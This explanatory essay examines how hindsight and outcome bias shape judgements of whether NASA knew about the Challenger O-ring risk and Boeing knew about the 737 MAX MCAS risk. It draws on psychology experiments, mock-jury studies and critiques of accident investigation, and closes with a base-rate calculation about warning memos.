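# Hindsight bias in judging whether the Challenger O-ring and Boeing MCAS risks were known beforehand

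## What happened in the two disasters, and what does it mean to say a risk was "known"?

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, or how well anyone foresaw it. It matters most when someone has to assign blame. After a disaster, investigators often find a memo or a test result that seems to describe the failure in advance, and readers conclude that the organisation knew. The sociologist Diane Vaughan and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, among others, argue that hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were to the people who received them. Their critics reply that this argument excuses decisions that were wrong given the evidence available at the time.

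The dispute is easiest to test where the public record is large, as it is for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. In both cases, engineers had raised concerns years before the fatal accidents about the part that later failed. Anyone judging the companies that build AI systems now faces a similar problem, because researchers at those companies see possible signs of misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims, or acting in ways, that its developers did not intend) and disagree about what they mean.

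### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing the six astronauts and one schoolteacher aboard. A presidential commission led by William Rogers traced the loss to a single joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) explains how the joint was supposed to work and why it failed.

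Each booster was a steel case packed with solid fuel. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, explains that the contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the case in segments because it made the boosters in Utah and sent them to Florida by rail. Where two segments met, a tongue on the rim of the upper one (the tang) fit into a groove on the rim of the lower one (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap between the metal faces. Thiokol added the second ring as a backup and packed putty on the fuel side to keep burning gas off the rubber.

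The seal has to form in a fraction of a second. At ignition, gas pressure pushes on the putty, the putty compresses the air in front of it, and the air drives the first O-ring into the gap. The same pressure also widens the gap, because the case walls on either side of the joint are thinner than the joint and bulge outward. This bends the tang and the inner flange of the clevis apart, a movement engineers called joint rotation. The Rogers Commission estimated that the gap at the first ring could grow by as much as 0.029 inches, opening fastest about 200 to 300 milliseconds after ignition and reaching its full width by about 600 milliseconds. A ring that has been compressed in its channel for weeks must spring back fast enough to fill the gap as it widens.

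Cold rubber springs back slowly. A compressed O-ring at 75°F is five times more responsive than one at 30°F, and the coldest part of the failed joint was at about 28°F (−2°C) at launch. Cold also makes it harder for the ring to seal a tight joint, where the squashed ring fills its channel and touches every wall, leaving no space for gas to get behind it and push it into place. A cold ring stays in that position, while a warm one soon springs free. The Commission estimated that the gap in the failed joint averaged 0.004 inches before ignition. In small-scale tests with a gap of that size, the rings failed to seal at 25°F and did not seal consistently without leakage until 55°F.

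Cameras recorded puffs of smoke from the joint within the first three seconds of flight. A flame appeared at about 58 seconds, and the leaking gas later breached the external fuel tank.

The Commission called the joint's design "unacceptably sensitive to a number of factors", including the cold, the dimensions of the segments and the effects of reusing them. It also found that before the accident neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed. The account above, with its milliseconds and thousandths of an inch, comes largely from the investigation. Engineers in 1985 knew parts of it, such as the joint rotation they had measured as early as 1977, but they did not know the whole sequence.

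### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320 and believed it had no time to design an airliner from scratch, so it put larger engines on its existing 737. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the consequences of that choice.

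The old engines already hung only 17 inches off the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up. As a result, when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high, engine thrust tended to pitch the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wing loses lift. Pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken in a steep test turn that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, requires for certification, where the rules call for a smooth force. Boeing's engineers first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these proved unsatisfactory, so they settled on software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack rose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail.

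Every 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. A falsely high reading from that sensor could therefore activate MCAS when the aircraft was not close to stalling. Pilots could bring the nose back up, but MCAS could push it down repeatedly while the false reading persisted.

On 28 October 2018, just after a mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor, a faulty reading from it set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit worked out the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, which saved the aircraft. The captain logged several warnings but did not mention cutting the power. The next day another crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189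 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard and bringing the total deaths to 346.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

When people look back on events like these, hindsight bias can take three forms, which Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish in *Hindsight Bias*. People may misremember what they thought beforehand, come to see the event as having been objectively likely, or overrate their own ability to have predicted it. Any of these can occur without the others.

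Outcome bias is a different error, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decider could know. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decider. Even so, they rated the thinking as better when the result was good.

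Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation that kills one patient in twenty, and the patient dies. One reviewer hears of the death and decides the surgeon should have seen that this patient was unlikely to survive. This is hindsight bias, because knowing the outcome has made the reviewer overestimate the earlier risk. A second reviewer accepts that the risk was one in twenty and worth taking, but thinks less of the surgeon because the patient died. This is outcome bias, and correcting the odds would not remove it, because the reviewer already has them right. The surgeon may still have made a mistake, such as misreading the chart, even though both reviewers are biased.

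### Five meanings of "they knew"

The words "they knew" can stand for at least five claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Recorded: someone had written the hazard down. A Marshall memo of January 1978 called proper sealing of the booster joint "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure".
2. Expected: someone thought an accident likely. An engineer who went to bed on 27 January 1986 believing that the joint would probably fail in the morning knew in this sense.
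3. Informed: the person who decided had the information. Boeing's chief project engineer on the MAX lacked it, since he approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.
4. Believed: the person who decided took the danger to be real and serious. Marshall's booster managers had the data on O-ring damage from earlier flights and thought that they had ample margin to keep flying.
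5. Should have believed: a competent person in that post would have taken the danger seriously. The Rogers Commission made a claim of this kind when it found that a careful analysis of past flights would have linked O-ring damage to cold.

A hazard can be documented without the person making the decision learning of it. The Lion Air crew of 28 October found a remedy that the crew of 29 October never heard about. A person can also have the information and draw the wrong conclusion from it, as the Marshall managers did. Whether someone should have believed a warning depends partly on standards of competence, so a memo alone is not enough to answer that question.

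In practice, the most common mistake is to treat a record of a risk as proof that people believed it. The Rogers Commission established that Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote the 1978 memo, that his superior John Miller signed it, and that it went to Glenn Eudy, Marshall's chief engineer for the booster motor. In the eight years between the memo and the accident, NASA had a run of successful test firings and flew two dozen shuttle missions. The memo therefore doesn't prove that NASA knew the joint would fail, though it can look that way to someone who knows about the accident. Eudy himself had written in a 1977 letter that the "first choice should be to correct the design". After the accident, according to *The Challenger Accident*, he was among the managers who explained that they had had no data showing serious problems. That explanation is self-serving, and readers may reasonably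 discount it, but the letter doesn't disprove it, because it is evidence of what Eudy thought in 1977.

Engineering terms for the severity of a failure can be mistaken for predictions that it will happen. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". In a hazard assessment, that word grades how bad the consequence would be if a pilot reacted that slowly, not how often real pilots would do so. Similarly, NASA's label for the booster joint from December 1982, "Criticality 1", meant that the joint had no backup and that its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, but did not indicate how likely failure was. Such labels still count towards the fifth claim, since anyone who learns that a failure would be fatal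 has good reason to look harder at how likely it is.

Evidence that anyone expected an accident is harder to find than evidence of worry. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, met colleagues on the afternoon before the launch to discuss the forecast. In an interview after the accident, which the Rogers Commission quoted, he recalled that the engineers were "very adamant about their concerns" because "we were way below our data base". That is a sound reason to delay a launch, but it describes a lack of evidence and does not estimate the chance of failure. Although memory of what people expected is least reliable after an accident, the objection itself does not depend on Ebeling's memory, because Thiokol's engineers presented it to NASA with charts the evening before the launch.

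Saying that an organisation knew about a risk can also mislead. "NASA knew" can make Ray's memo and the signature of an official who never saw it sound like the work of one person.

The Rogers Commission, the official inquiry into Challenger, found that those who decided to launch were "unaware of the recent history of problems concerning the O-rings and the joint". Jesse Moore, who ran space flight at NASA headquarters, and Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, did not know that since July 1985 the joint problem had carried a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying unless someone waived it. They also did not know that Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, had waived it for six launches in a row. Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone" about the O-ring problem. The Commission rejected this, pointing out that the paperwork for Challenger's last flight did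 not mention O-rings. On this reading, Mulloy and his colleagues had been told about the risk but did not believe it, and the top officials had not been told.

Four months later a second inquiry disagreed about the top officials. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that information on the joint's flaws "had been presented to all levels of Shuttle management", and that technical managers had failed to understand or fully accept how serious the problem was. The committee therefore placed the breakdown at "believed" and treated poor communication as a lesser matter. A later chapter of the Rogers Commission's own report partly supports this view, finding that a briefing at headquarters in August 1985 was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. The two inquiries' findings are compatible if they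 concern different facts. The history of erosion (hot gas burning the rings) reached headquarters, but the constraint, the waivers and the engineers' objections on the last evening did not reach Moore or Aldrich. In that case, the Commission's phrase "unaware of the recent history" is too sweeping, and the House committee's wording fits the record better.

The Marshall history goes further than either inquiry. *The Challenger Accident* summarises the Commission's view as being that managers "had known (or should have known)" of the hazard, a phrase that merges the fourth and fifth claims. It objects that the investigations "tended to read history backwards" and ignored the favourable test results. According to the history, the managers had studied the joint, concluded that it was safe and told their superiors so. Much of the evidence for this comes from the people being criticised, although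 documents from before the accident support part of it. Even if the account is entirely correct, it answers only the charge that the managers believed the joint was dangerous and flew anyway. The House committee's main complaint was "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years", and an honest belief that the joint was safe does not answer that complaint if the managers reached it through bad engineering.

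## How strong is hindsight bias when it is measured?

The Marshall history argues that investigators interpreted the Challenger record in light of the accident. That criticism rests on an assumption about how people reason once they know an outcome, which psychologists have tested since the 1970s. Most have found that knowing an outcome raises people's estimates of how likely it was, usually modestly. In mock trials, the effect has been large enough to raise the share of participants who decide against the defendant from a minority to a majority.

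### Two ways to measure it

Every measurement of hindsight bias needs a baseline foresight judgement, made by someone who does not know the outcome. Researchers can give separate groups the same description of an event, tell only some groups the outcome, and compare the estimates. Or they can ask people to forecast an event and, once it is over, ask the same people to recall their forecasts. Comparing groups works for any historical event but cannot show whether one person's opinion changed. Asking for recall can show this, but only for events the researchers knew were coming.

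The best-known group comparison is Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four ways it could have ended. One group read only the passage. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different ending as the true one, so three of them were given false information. Everyone then divided 100% among the four endings by how likely each seemed from the passage.

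The 20 students who had read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average. The 20 who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%, which is 23.4 percentage points higher. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won put the probability of a Gurkha victory at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% in the group that had read no ending. The 23.4-point shift was the largest of the 24 that Fischhoff measured. The smallest was 3.6 points and the mean was 10.8, but all 24 were towards the ending that the students had read, whether it was true or false.

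Some upward revision is reasonable after learning the outcome. Someone who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four near-identical wars should raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances after they win a fifth (by simple counting, from 50% to 60%). Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points above the baseline on average. Another 94 students guessed how students who did not know the ending had answered, which is close to what an accident investigator has to do. Their guesses were 8.7 points too high on average. Individual comparisons are unreliable because each group had only about 20 people. When students tried to ignore the British victory, their estimate for it barely differed from the baseline, at 29.8% against 29.4%.

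The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read no ending rated the relevance of this fact at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.78 for those who read that the British had won and 4.11 for those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Knowing that the Challenger O-ring failed may likewise make an old memo about it seem more important.

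Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) used the recall design to study forecasts of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Just before the trips, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. Two weeks to six months afterward, they tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Fischhoff reports that too many of the events people had rated as nearly impossible came about, but almost none of these surprises remained in the forecasts they remembered.

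These tasks measured different forms of the bias, which Roese and Vohs call memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability. The Nixon study measured memory distortion. The Gurkha passage roughly measured a sense of inevitability when students estimated the odds. Fischhoff came closest to measuring foreseeability when he asked what people would have said without the ending. Blame depends mostly on foreseeability, because the people working on a machine may be unable to see a failure coming even when it is physically inevitable.

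### The size of the average effect

Researchers usually express the shift as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found similar effects. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39. At that size, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

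Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants, and found an average *d* of 0.60. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and tested 431 people in Brazil. They also found no significant difference, with a pooled *d* of 0.12. Chen's team repeated a related experiment from 1977 with 608 people and found a *d* of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain for obscure events in which readers have no stake, such as those in Fischhoff's passages.

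The bias can also disappear when the outcome looks like luck. Wasserman and colleagues (1991) gave some readers of a Fischhoff-style battle story a reason for the result. Knowing the result did not raise people's estimates when the reason was a freak downpour in the dry season, but the bias appeared in full when the reason was the winning troops' discipline. Challenger resembles the second case, because the Rogers Commission explained in physical detail why a cold ring fails to seal, and an outcome with a clear cause tends to look predictable afterwards.

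Part of the shift may be a by-product of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, another replication study, describes experiments by Groß and colleagues (2023) in which people estimated some values and then learned the true values of other items of the same kind. They later remembered their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, even though they had not seen the answers to those questions, and their estimates for new items improved.

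### Verdicts on a flood and a derailment

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias when blame is at stake. They showed 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the river in winter and raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam it. A flood would cost $1,000,000, so hiring the operator made sense if the chance of a preventable flood in any year was above 10%. This threshold comes from a standard legal test of reasonable care, formulated by the American judge Learned Hand, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the probability of that harm.

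The testimony was mixed, as it usually is in real cases. A memo from the city's disaster commission had warned of flooding and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years but had never risen as high as the new bridge. The commission's chairman dismissed the engineer behind the warning as overzealous.

Of the 25 students who heard all this as a planning hearing, 6 (24%) would have hired the operator. Of the 51 who heard it as a lawsuit after a flood, 29 (57%) said the city should have hired one. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is wide, from about 11 to 54 percentage points. The 10% threshold helps explain how a modest bias could have such a large effect, since a small change in a student's estimate, from 8% to 12%, reverses the verdict. Kamin and Rachlinski also acknowledge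 that some students may have chosen a verdict first and then picked a number to match.

*Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (Hastie, Schkade and Payne, 1999) reports the experiment closest to the position of NASA or Boeing, because a safety authority had already declared the hazard. The researchers showed 277 adults eligible for jury service a 15-minute video about a railroad. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, had ordered the railroad to stop running trains over a stretch of track until it improved the line. A third of the participants were in a condition where no accident had happened, and they decided whether the order should stand. The rest learned that a train had derailed and polluted a river, and decided whether the railroad had been reckless enough to owe punitive damages, which are added to compensation as punishment. Half the participants took the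 role of jurors, and half gave their opinion as citizens.

Hastie and Viscusi (1998), in *What Juries Can't Do Well*, pooled the two roles and reported that 33% of participants decided against the railroad in foresight and 67% in hindsight. They also gave the case to 95 state judges and concluded that judges resist hindsight bias better than jurors do. Exxon, which was then fighting a punitive award of about $5 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, paid for part of the research. Richard Lempert, a law professor and sociologist, obtained the separate figures for each role and published them in a critique, *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* (1999).

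| Role | Against the railroad: foresight | Against the railroad: hindsight | Estimated chance of a serious accident: foresight | Estimated chance of a serious accident: hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors | 37% | 59% | 37% | 56% |
| Citizens | 29% | 75% | 32% | 63% |
| Judges | 15% | 25% | 20% | 36% |

Verdicts shifted about half as much among people thinking as jurors as among people giving a personal opinion. The judges' verdicts shifted least, and the change was not statistically significant. However, their estimates of the danger rose by 16 points, nearly as much as the jurors' 19. The judges seem to have been about as prone to hindsight bias as the jurors, but less likely to punish because of a higher estimate.

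Lempert also found that the foresight and hindsight groups had not read the same facts. The foresight group read twice that no train had derailed at the bridge in its 20 years of service. It also read that derailments usually do limited damage, and that a train of a hundred or so cars often includes just one tank car of detergent, the cargo that could harm the river. The hindsight group read the first fact once and neither of the others, and it was told that the railroad's negligence was already established. Those differences alone could have led the groups to answer differently.

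Hastie and Viscusi (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, replied that the groups had the same information apart from the accident, and that any difference in wording affected judges and jurors equally. The point about wording supports their comparison of judges with jurors, but not their estimate of the gap between foresight and hindsight. Lempert has better evidence on whether the information matched, because he quotes the experiment's materials. The jurors' 22-point shift is therefore probably too high, though Lempert thinks jurors probably have the bias.

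Both sides used Challenger as an example. Lempert argued that estimates of the risk of a cold-weather launch were probably far more accurate after the explosion than before it. Hastie and Viscusi answered that it would be unfair to judge NASA's managers by what people learned only from the disaster. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lempert's claim is about the size of the risk, and he agrees that punishment should depend on what the decision-maker could see at the time.

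He adds that knowing how an accident happened helps an outsider judge whether an expert organisation could have found the danger beforehand. If the cause turns out to be simple and the organisation could have exposed it with tests, it is not biased to count that against the organisation. Hindsight can therefore provide real evidence that someone should have believed a warning, as well as exaggerate the case for it.

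### When the odds are fixed

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey told students the odds in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, so that learning the result gave them no reason to revise the risk. In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Twenty students rated his doctor's decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, students rated the decision higher after a success 44% of the time and higher after a failure 9% of the time. They rated the remaining pairs equally, often because they remembered their earlier answer.

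*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, avoided the memory problem by showing each of 692 adults only one version of the heart case. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure (*d* = 1.10). When the patient made the decision, *d* was 0.77. Both effects are well above the average hindsight bias in the meta-analyses, but they come from a single scenario and a different kind of task.

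The bias also appeared among the 44 people, a small minority, who said that the outcome should not count (*d* = 0.64). When asked whether the outcome should count, participants in every group averaged above 4 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant "definitely yes". For most people, judging a decision by its result seems to be as much a considered view as a lapse.

Baron and Hershey point out that when a judge knows little about what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision, and they give space-shuttle accidents as an example. Such a result is a good reason to open an inquiry. Once the inquiry has established what the decision-maker knew, the result is no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

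### How well the remedies work

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski split their 51 flood jurors into two groups. The judge told one group that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. In that group 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% in the group that got no warning. Groups of 25 and 26 are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but in the earlier experiments they review, alerting people to the bias, urging them to try harder and paying them for unbiased answers all failed.

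Considering other outcomes works better when people have to do it in writing. In the experiments that reduced hindsight bias, participants had to state reasons why something else might have happened, or list the facts that supported each possible outcome. Asking people only to imagine alternatives, as the flood jurors were asked to do, does not seem to be enough. Even the written exercise reduces the bias without eliminating it. For outcome bias, Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and colleagues (2016), who reduced it by drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a judgement.

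The people in the railroad study did not deliberate together, and Lempert hoped that discussion among jurors would reduce hindsight bias. Hastie and Viscusi accept that the lack of deliberation is a reason for caution about their results, but they answer that research comparing groups with individuals gives little evidence that discussion corrects a strong bias the members share.

Only withholding the outcome fully prevents hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss splitting a trial so that jurors rule on negligence before they hear about the accident, but they concede that jurors would probably guess, and no court had tried it for this purpose. *Hindsight Bias & Tort Liability* (1999) recommends testing a milder change, separate trials of liability and damages, which might keep the scale of the harm from jurors while they decide who was at fault. In the railroad experiment, however, learning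 that there had been an accident swayed people, and it made no difference whether the derailment cost $240,000 or $24 million. People judging Challenger or the 737 MAX cannot be kept from knowing that accidents happened.

### From an average to a verdict

None of the mock trials had a right answer to compare the judgments with. Nobody knows the true chance of a flood in the Duluth case, so the experiment shows that the two groups differed but not which was more accurate. Kamin and Rachlinski allow that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened, which they call a "foresight bias". If so, the students who knew about the flood may have judged the risk better than those who did not.

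One can also infer little about any one person's verdict from the averages. In the flood case, 24% of the students who didn't know the outcome would have hired the operator, and 57% of those who knew it blamed the city. If the groups were otherwise alike, about four in ten of those who blamed the city would have reached the same view beforehand. A reader who concludes that Marshall's managers or Boeing's engineers were negligent may likewise have been persuaded by the accident, or may have been ready to conclude the same from the same documents a week before it. To tell which conclusions are sound, one has to look at judgements that people made before the outcome, such as the objections that Thiokol's engineers raised on the evening before the launch.

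## How can an accident report make warnings look clearer than they were?

Most people learn about the warnings before a disaster from an accident report, written by investigators who already knew what had failed when they went through the files. Sidney Dekker, the engineering researcher David Woods and the anaesthetist Richard Cook argue that this knowledge affects which parts of the record investigators select and how they arrange them, as well as how they estimate the risk. If so, even a reader with perfect judgement would conclude from the report that the warnings had been clearer than they were.

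### Four habits of investigators

On 20 December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The Colombian investigators concluded that the crew had been hurrying. They quoted the captain asking the first officer to "keep the speed up in the descent". They also quoted the first officer's answer when a controller offered a straight-in landing about ten minutes later: "we'll have to scramble to get down".

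Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, objects that the investigators gathered such remarks from over half an hour of flight and left out what happened in between. Each remark had its own reason at the time and may have been unrelated to the others. In his view, the investigators settled on "hurry" as their theme and then searched for evidence of it, so the evidence was bound to fit. His handbook for investigators, *The Field Guide*, says such cherry-picking robs data of its original meaning.

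Dekker is probably too hard on the Cali investigators. The flight had left almost two hours late, the captain had said he wanted to speed up the arrival, and "scramble" is a plain description of the approach the crew was accepting. The remarks are decent evidence that the crew was hurrying, but they don't show that the hurry was unusual, because crews who run late and land safely presumably say similar things, and nobody has a reason to transcribe them.

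Reports also tend to assume that people noticed the information in front of them. Shortly before the Cali crash, the aircraft turned left, towards the mountains. Boeing, its manufacturer, gave the investigators a list of instruments that would have shown the turn, including a map display with a curved path, a needle showing that the aircraft was off course, and an indicator showing about 16 degrees of bank. What some of these showed depended on what the crew had selected or tuned. Dekker distinguishes available data from data that people could observe, given their other tasks and where their attention was.

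Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, list mistakes that reviewers make once they know the outcome. Reviewers assume that someone who showed knowledge in one setting, such as an exam, could recall it in any other. They also assume that the goal that turned out to matter most was obviously the most important at the time. Reviewers then tend to conclude that the people who seem to have missed the obvious weren't trying hard enough.

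Woods and Cook's best evidence comes from the 1940s, when investigators were blaming American military crashes on pilots who had the right information on their instruments. Fitts and Jones (1947) found that pilots misread displays or operated the wrong control fairly often, especially when busy, and that cockpit design made particular mistakes more likely. Usually these mistakes didn't cause an accident, because the pilot caught them or nothing else went wrong.

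This research mostly concerns people who had seconds or minutes to act. It applies less well to a manager who had a memo for months, because a pilot's divided attention is a poor explanation for a delay that long. A manager can still overlook a memo among many others or misjudge it under schedule pressure, but an investigator would need evidence that this happened.

Investigators can also look for a rule that someone broke. The Cali report faulted one of the pilots for entering a command in the flight computer without checking it and getting the other pilot's approval, as procedures required. Dekker replies that searching the manuals after an accident will nearly always turn up some rule the crew did not follow, and that crews depart from procedures on uneventful flights too. Where no written rule fits, investigators can appeal to a vague standard such as "good airmanship".

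His point about uneventful flights is strong, because a departure from procedure that happens on most flights can't explain why one of them crashed. But the rule about computer entries existed before the Cali flight, even though the investigators chose it from among many others afterwards. A pilot who broke it may deserve criticism even if the breach explains little. "Good airmanship" is much easier than that rule to reinterpret to fit the outcome.

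The last habit is listing what people could have done as if that explained what they did. In 1994, a USAir jet crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina, after flying into windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wrote that the aircraft could have escaped if the crew had held the nose 15 degrees up, set a specified thrust and raised the landing gear on schedule. Dekker accepts that such statements help in finding ways to prevent the next accident, but they do not explain why the crew acted otherwise. In the handbook chapter *They Should Have …*, he warns investigators against phrases such as "they failed to" and "if only they had" because they give the illusion of an explanation.

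Statements about what people could have done also make the history look like a series of wrong choices, because an investigator working backwards from a crash finds one point after another at which a different action would have prevented it. The people involved may not have thought they were choosing anything. NASA, for example, could have redesigned the booster joint in 1978, after Leon Ray's memo about hot gas leaks, but that doesn't explain why the engineers who kept the design thought it would work.

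### Rebuilding the situation

Dekker proposes working forwards instead, starting from local rationality, the principle that people's actions made sense to them given their knowledge, goals and attention at the time. Woods and Cook add that an action can be rational in this sense and still be a mistake. Dekker assumes the principle from the outset, so investigators can use it to decide what to look for, but not as a finding about any particular accident.

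*An Accident of History*, by the historian of science Peter Galison, reproduces much of the cockpit recording from Air Florida flight 90. On 13 January 1982 the aircraft, a Boeing 737, took off from Washington National Airport in snow, failed to climb and hit a bridge, killing 78 people. Ice had blocked a pressure probe in the engine inlets, so the main power gauge read 2.04, the correct setting for take-off, when the true figure was about 1.70. Boeing later reproduced the fault by taping over a probe, and found that the engine's other gauges still matched the lower power.

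Dekker sets out five steps, which would apply to this flight roughly as follows.

1. Lay out the events in order, in the words people in the trade would use and with as little psychology as possible. During the take-off run, at 16:00:02, the first officer asked whether something looked right. Over the next 21 seconds he said that it was not right, the captain told him that it was, and the first officer disagreed, then thought "maybe it is", then said he didn't know. At 16:00:31 the captain called out the speed beyond which the aircraft could no longer safely stop on the runway.
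2. Divide the events into episodes, and explain why the account starts where it does. It could start with the de-icing at the gate, or on the taxiway, where the first officer had noticed a difference between the two engines and put it down to hot air from the jet in front.
3. Work out what the surroundings were showing in each episode. On the runway, the main gauge indicated full take-off power and the others indicated less.
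4. Identify what people were trying to do, what they were attending to and what knowledge they were using. The crew had set the power by the main gauge, as the procedure required. The controller had told them to take off with "no delay", and another jet was two and a half miles away, coming in to land on the same runway.
5. Only then describe the events in psychological terms, and tie each term to evidence that another investigator could check. One might say that the crew trusted the main gauge over the others. The recording fits this but does not prove it, because the first officer never named the instrument that worried him.

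For the fourth step, the handbook chapter *Put Data in Context* suggests asking which cues people got and when, and what goals they were likely pursuing when they didn't yet know the outcome. Dekker acknowledges that the finished account is still an approximation that new evidence may overturn.

A report that quoted only the words "that's not right" would suggest that the first officer knew the take-off was going wrong. The full exchange shows that he suspected it and then wavered. It also shows that he raised the problem aloud almost half a minute before it was too late to stop, and that the captain dismissed it. Context can make a warning look weaker, but this one still looks substantial.

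### Choosing a cause

The law requires the NTSB to state a "probable cause" for each accident. Galison argues that this creates a conflict in its reports that he sees no way to resolve. Investigators try to trace the crash to one decisive action or part, but they also keep finding other conditions that were necessary for it to happen.

The NTSB's technical explanation for the crash of flight 90 was too little thrust combined with ice and snow on the wings. Investigators asked why there was ice on the wings, which led them to the de-icing trucks. One truck had a non-standard replacement nozzle and sprayed a mixture containing 18% glycol, the antifreeze ingredient, instead of the required 30%. Galison asks whether one should then conclude that the nozzle killed the passengers, or that the clerk who ordered it was responsible. Better arrangements for holding aircraft at the gate would also have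 shortened the wait between de-icing and take-off.

The cause that investigators choose affects which earlier documents will look like warnings. For example, a purchase order becomes important evidence if they blame the nozzle, and the first officer's doubts become important if they blame the captain. Woods and Cook say that the search for a cause tends to stop at the person closest to the failure who could have acted differently.

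In *System Effects*, Diane Vaughan similarly complains that the Rogers Commission blamed NASA's middle managers for failures of communication and left out the White House and congressional decisions that had cut the agency's budget. Investigators concerned mainly with those managers will give most weight to the memos that reached them, while investigators studying the budget would have read different files. Either report can be useful and contain no false statements, but the documents it quotes may not be the ones that stood out at the time.

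### The files nobody opens

Once investigators know which part failed, they read everything engineers wrote about it, but they have much less reason to read what engineers wrote about parts that worked. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter.

Suppose a spacecraft has 700 parts whose failure would destroy it, and exactly one of them is going to fail. The chance that someone has written an urgent memo about a part is 90% for the one that will fail and 10% for each of the 699 sound parts. After the accident, an investigator who opens the file on the failed part will probably find an urgent memo, and may well read it as a prediction.

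Before the accident, a manager would have had about 70 urgent memos on sound parts, and probably one on the part that was going to fail. The chance that a part with a memo is the fatal one is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 699 × 0.1) = 0.9 ÷ 70.8 ≈ 1.3%.

The memo raises the chance that the part is faulty above 1 in 700, or about 0.14%, but is far from enough to identify it as the faulty part. How much the memo raises that chance depends mostly on how often engineers write such memos about parts that turn out to be sound.

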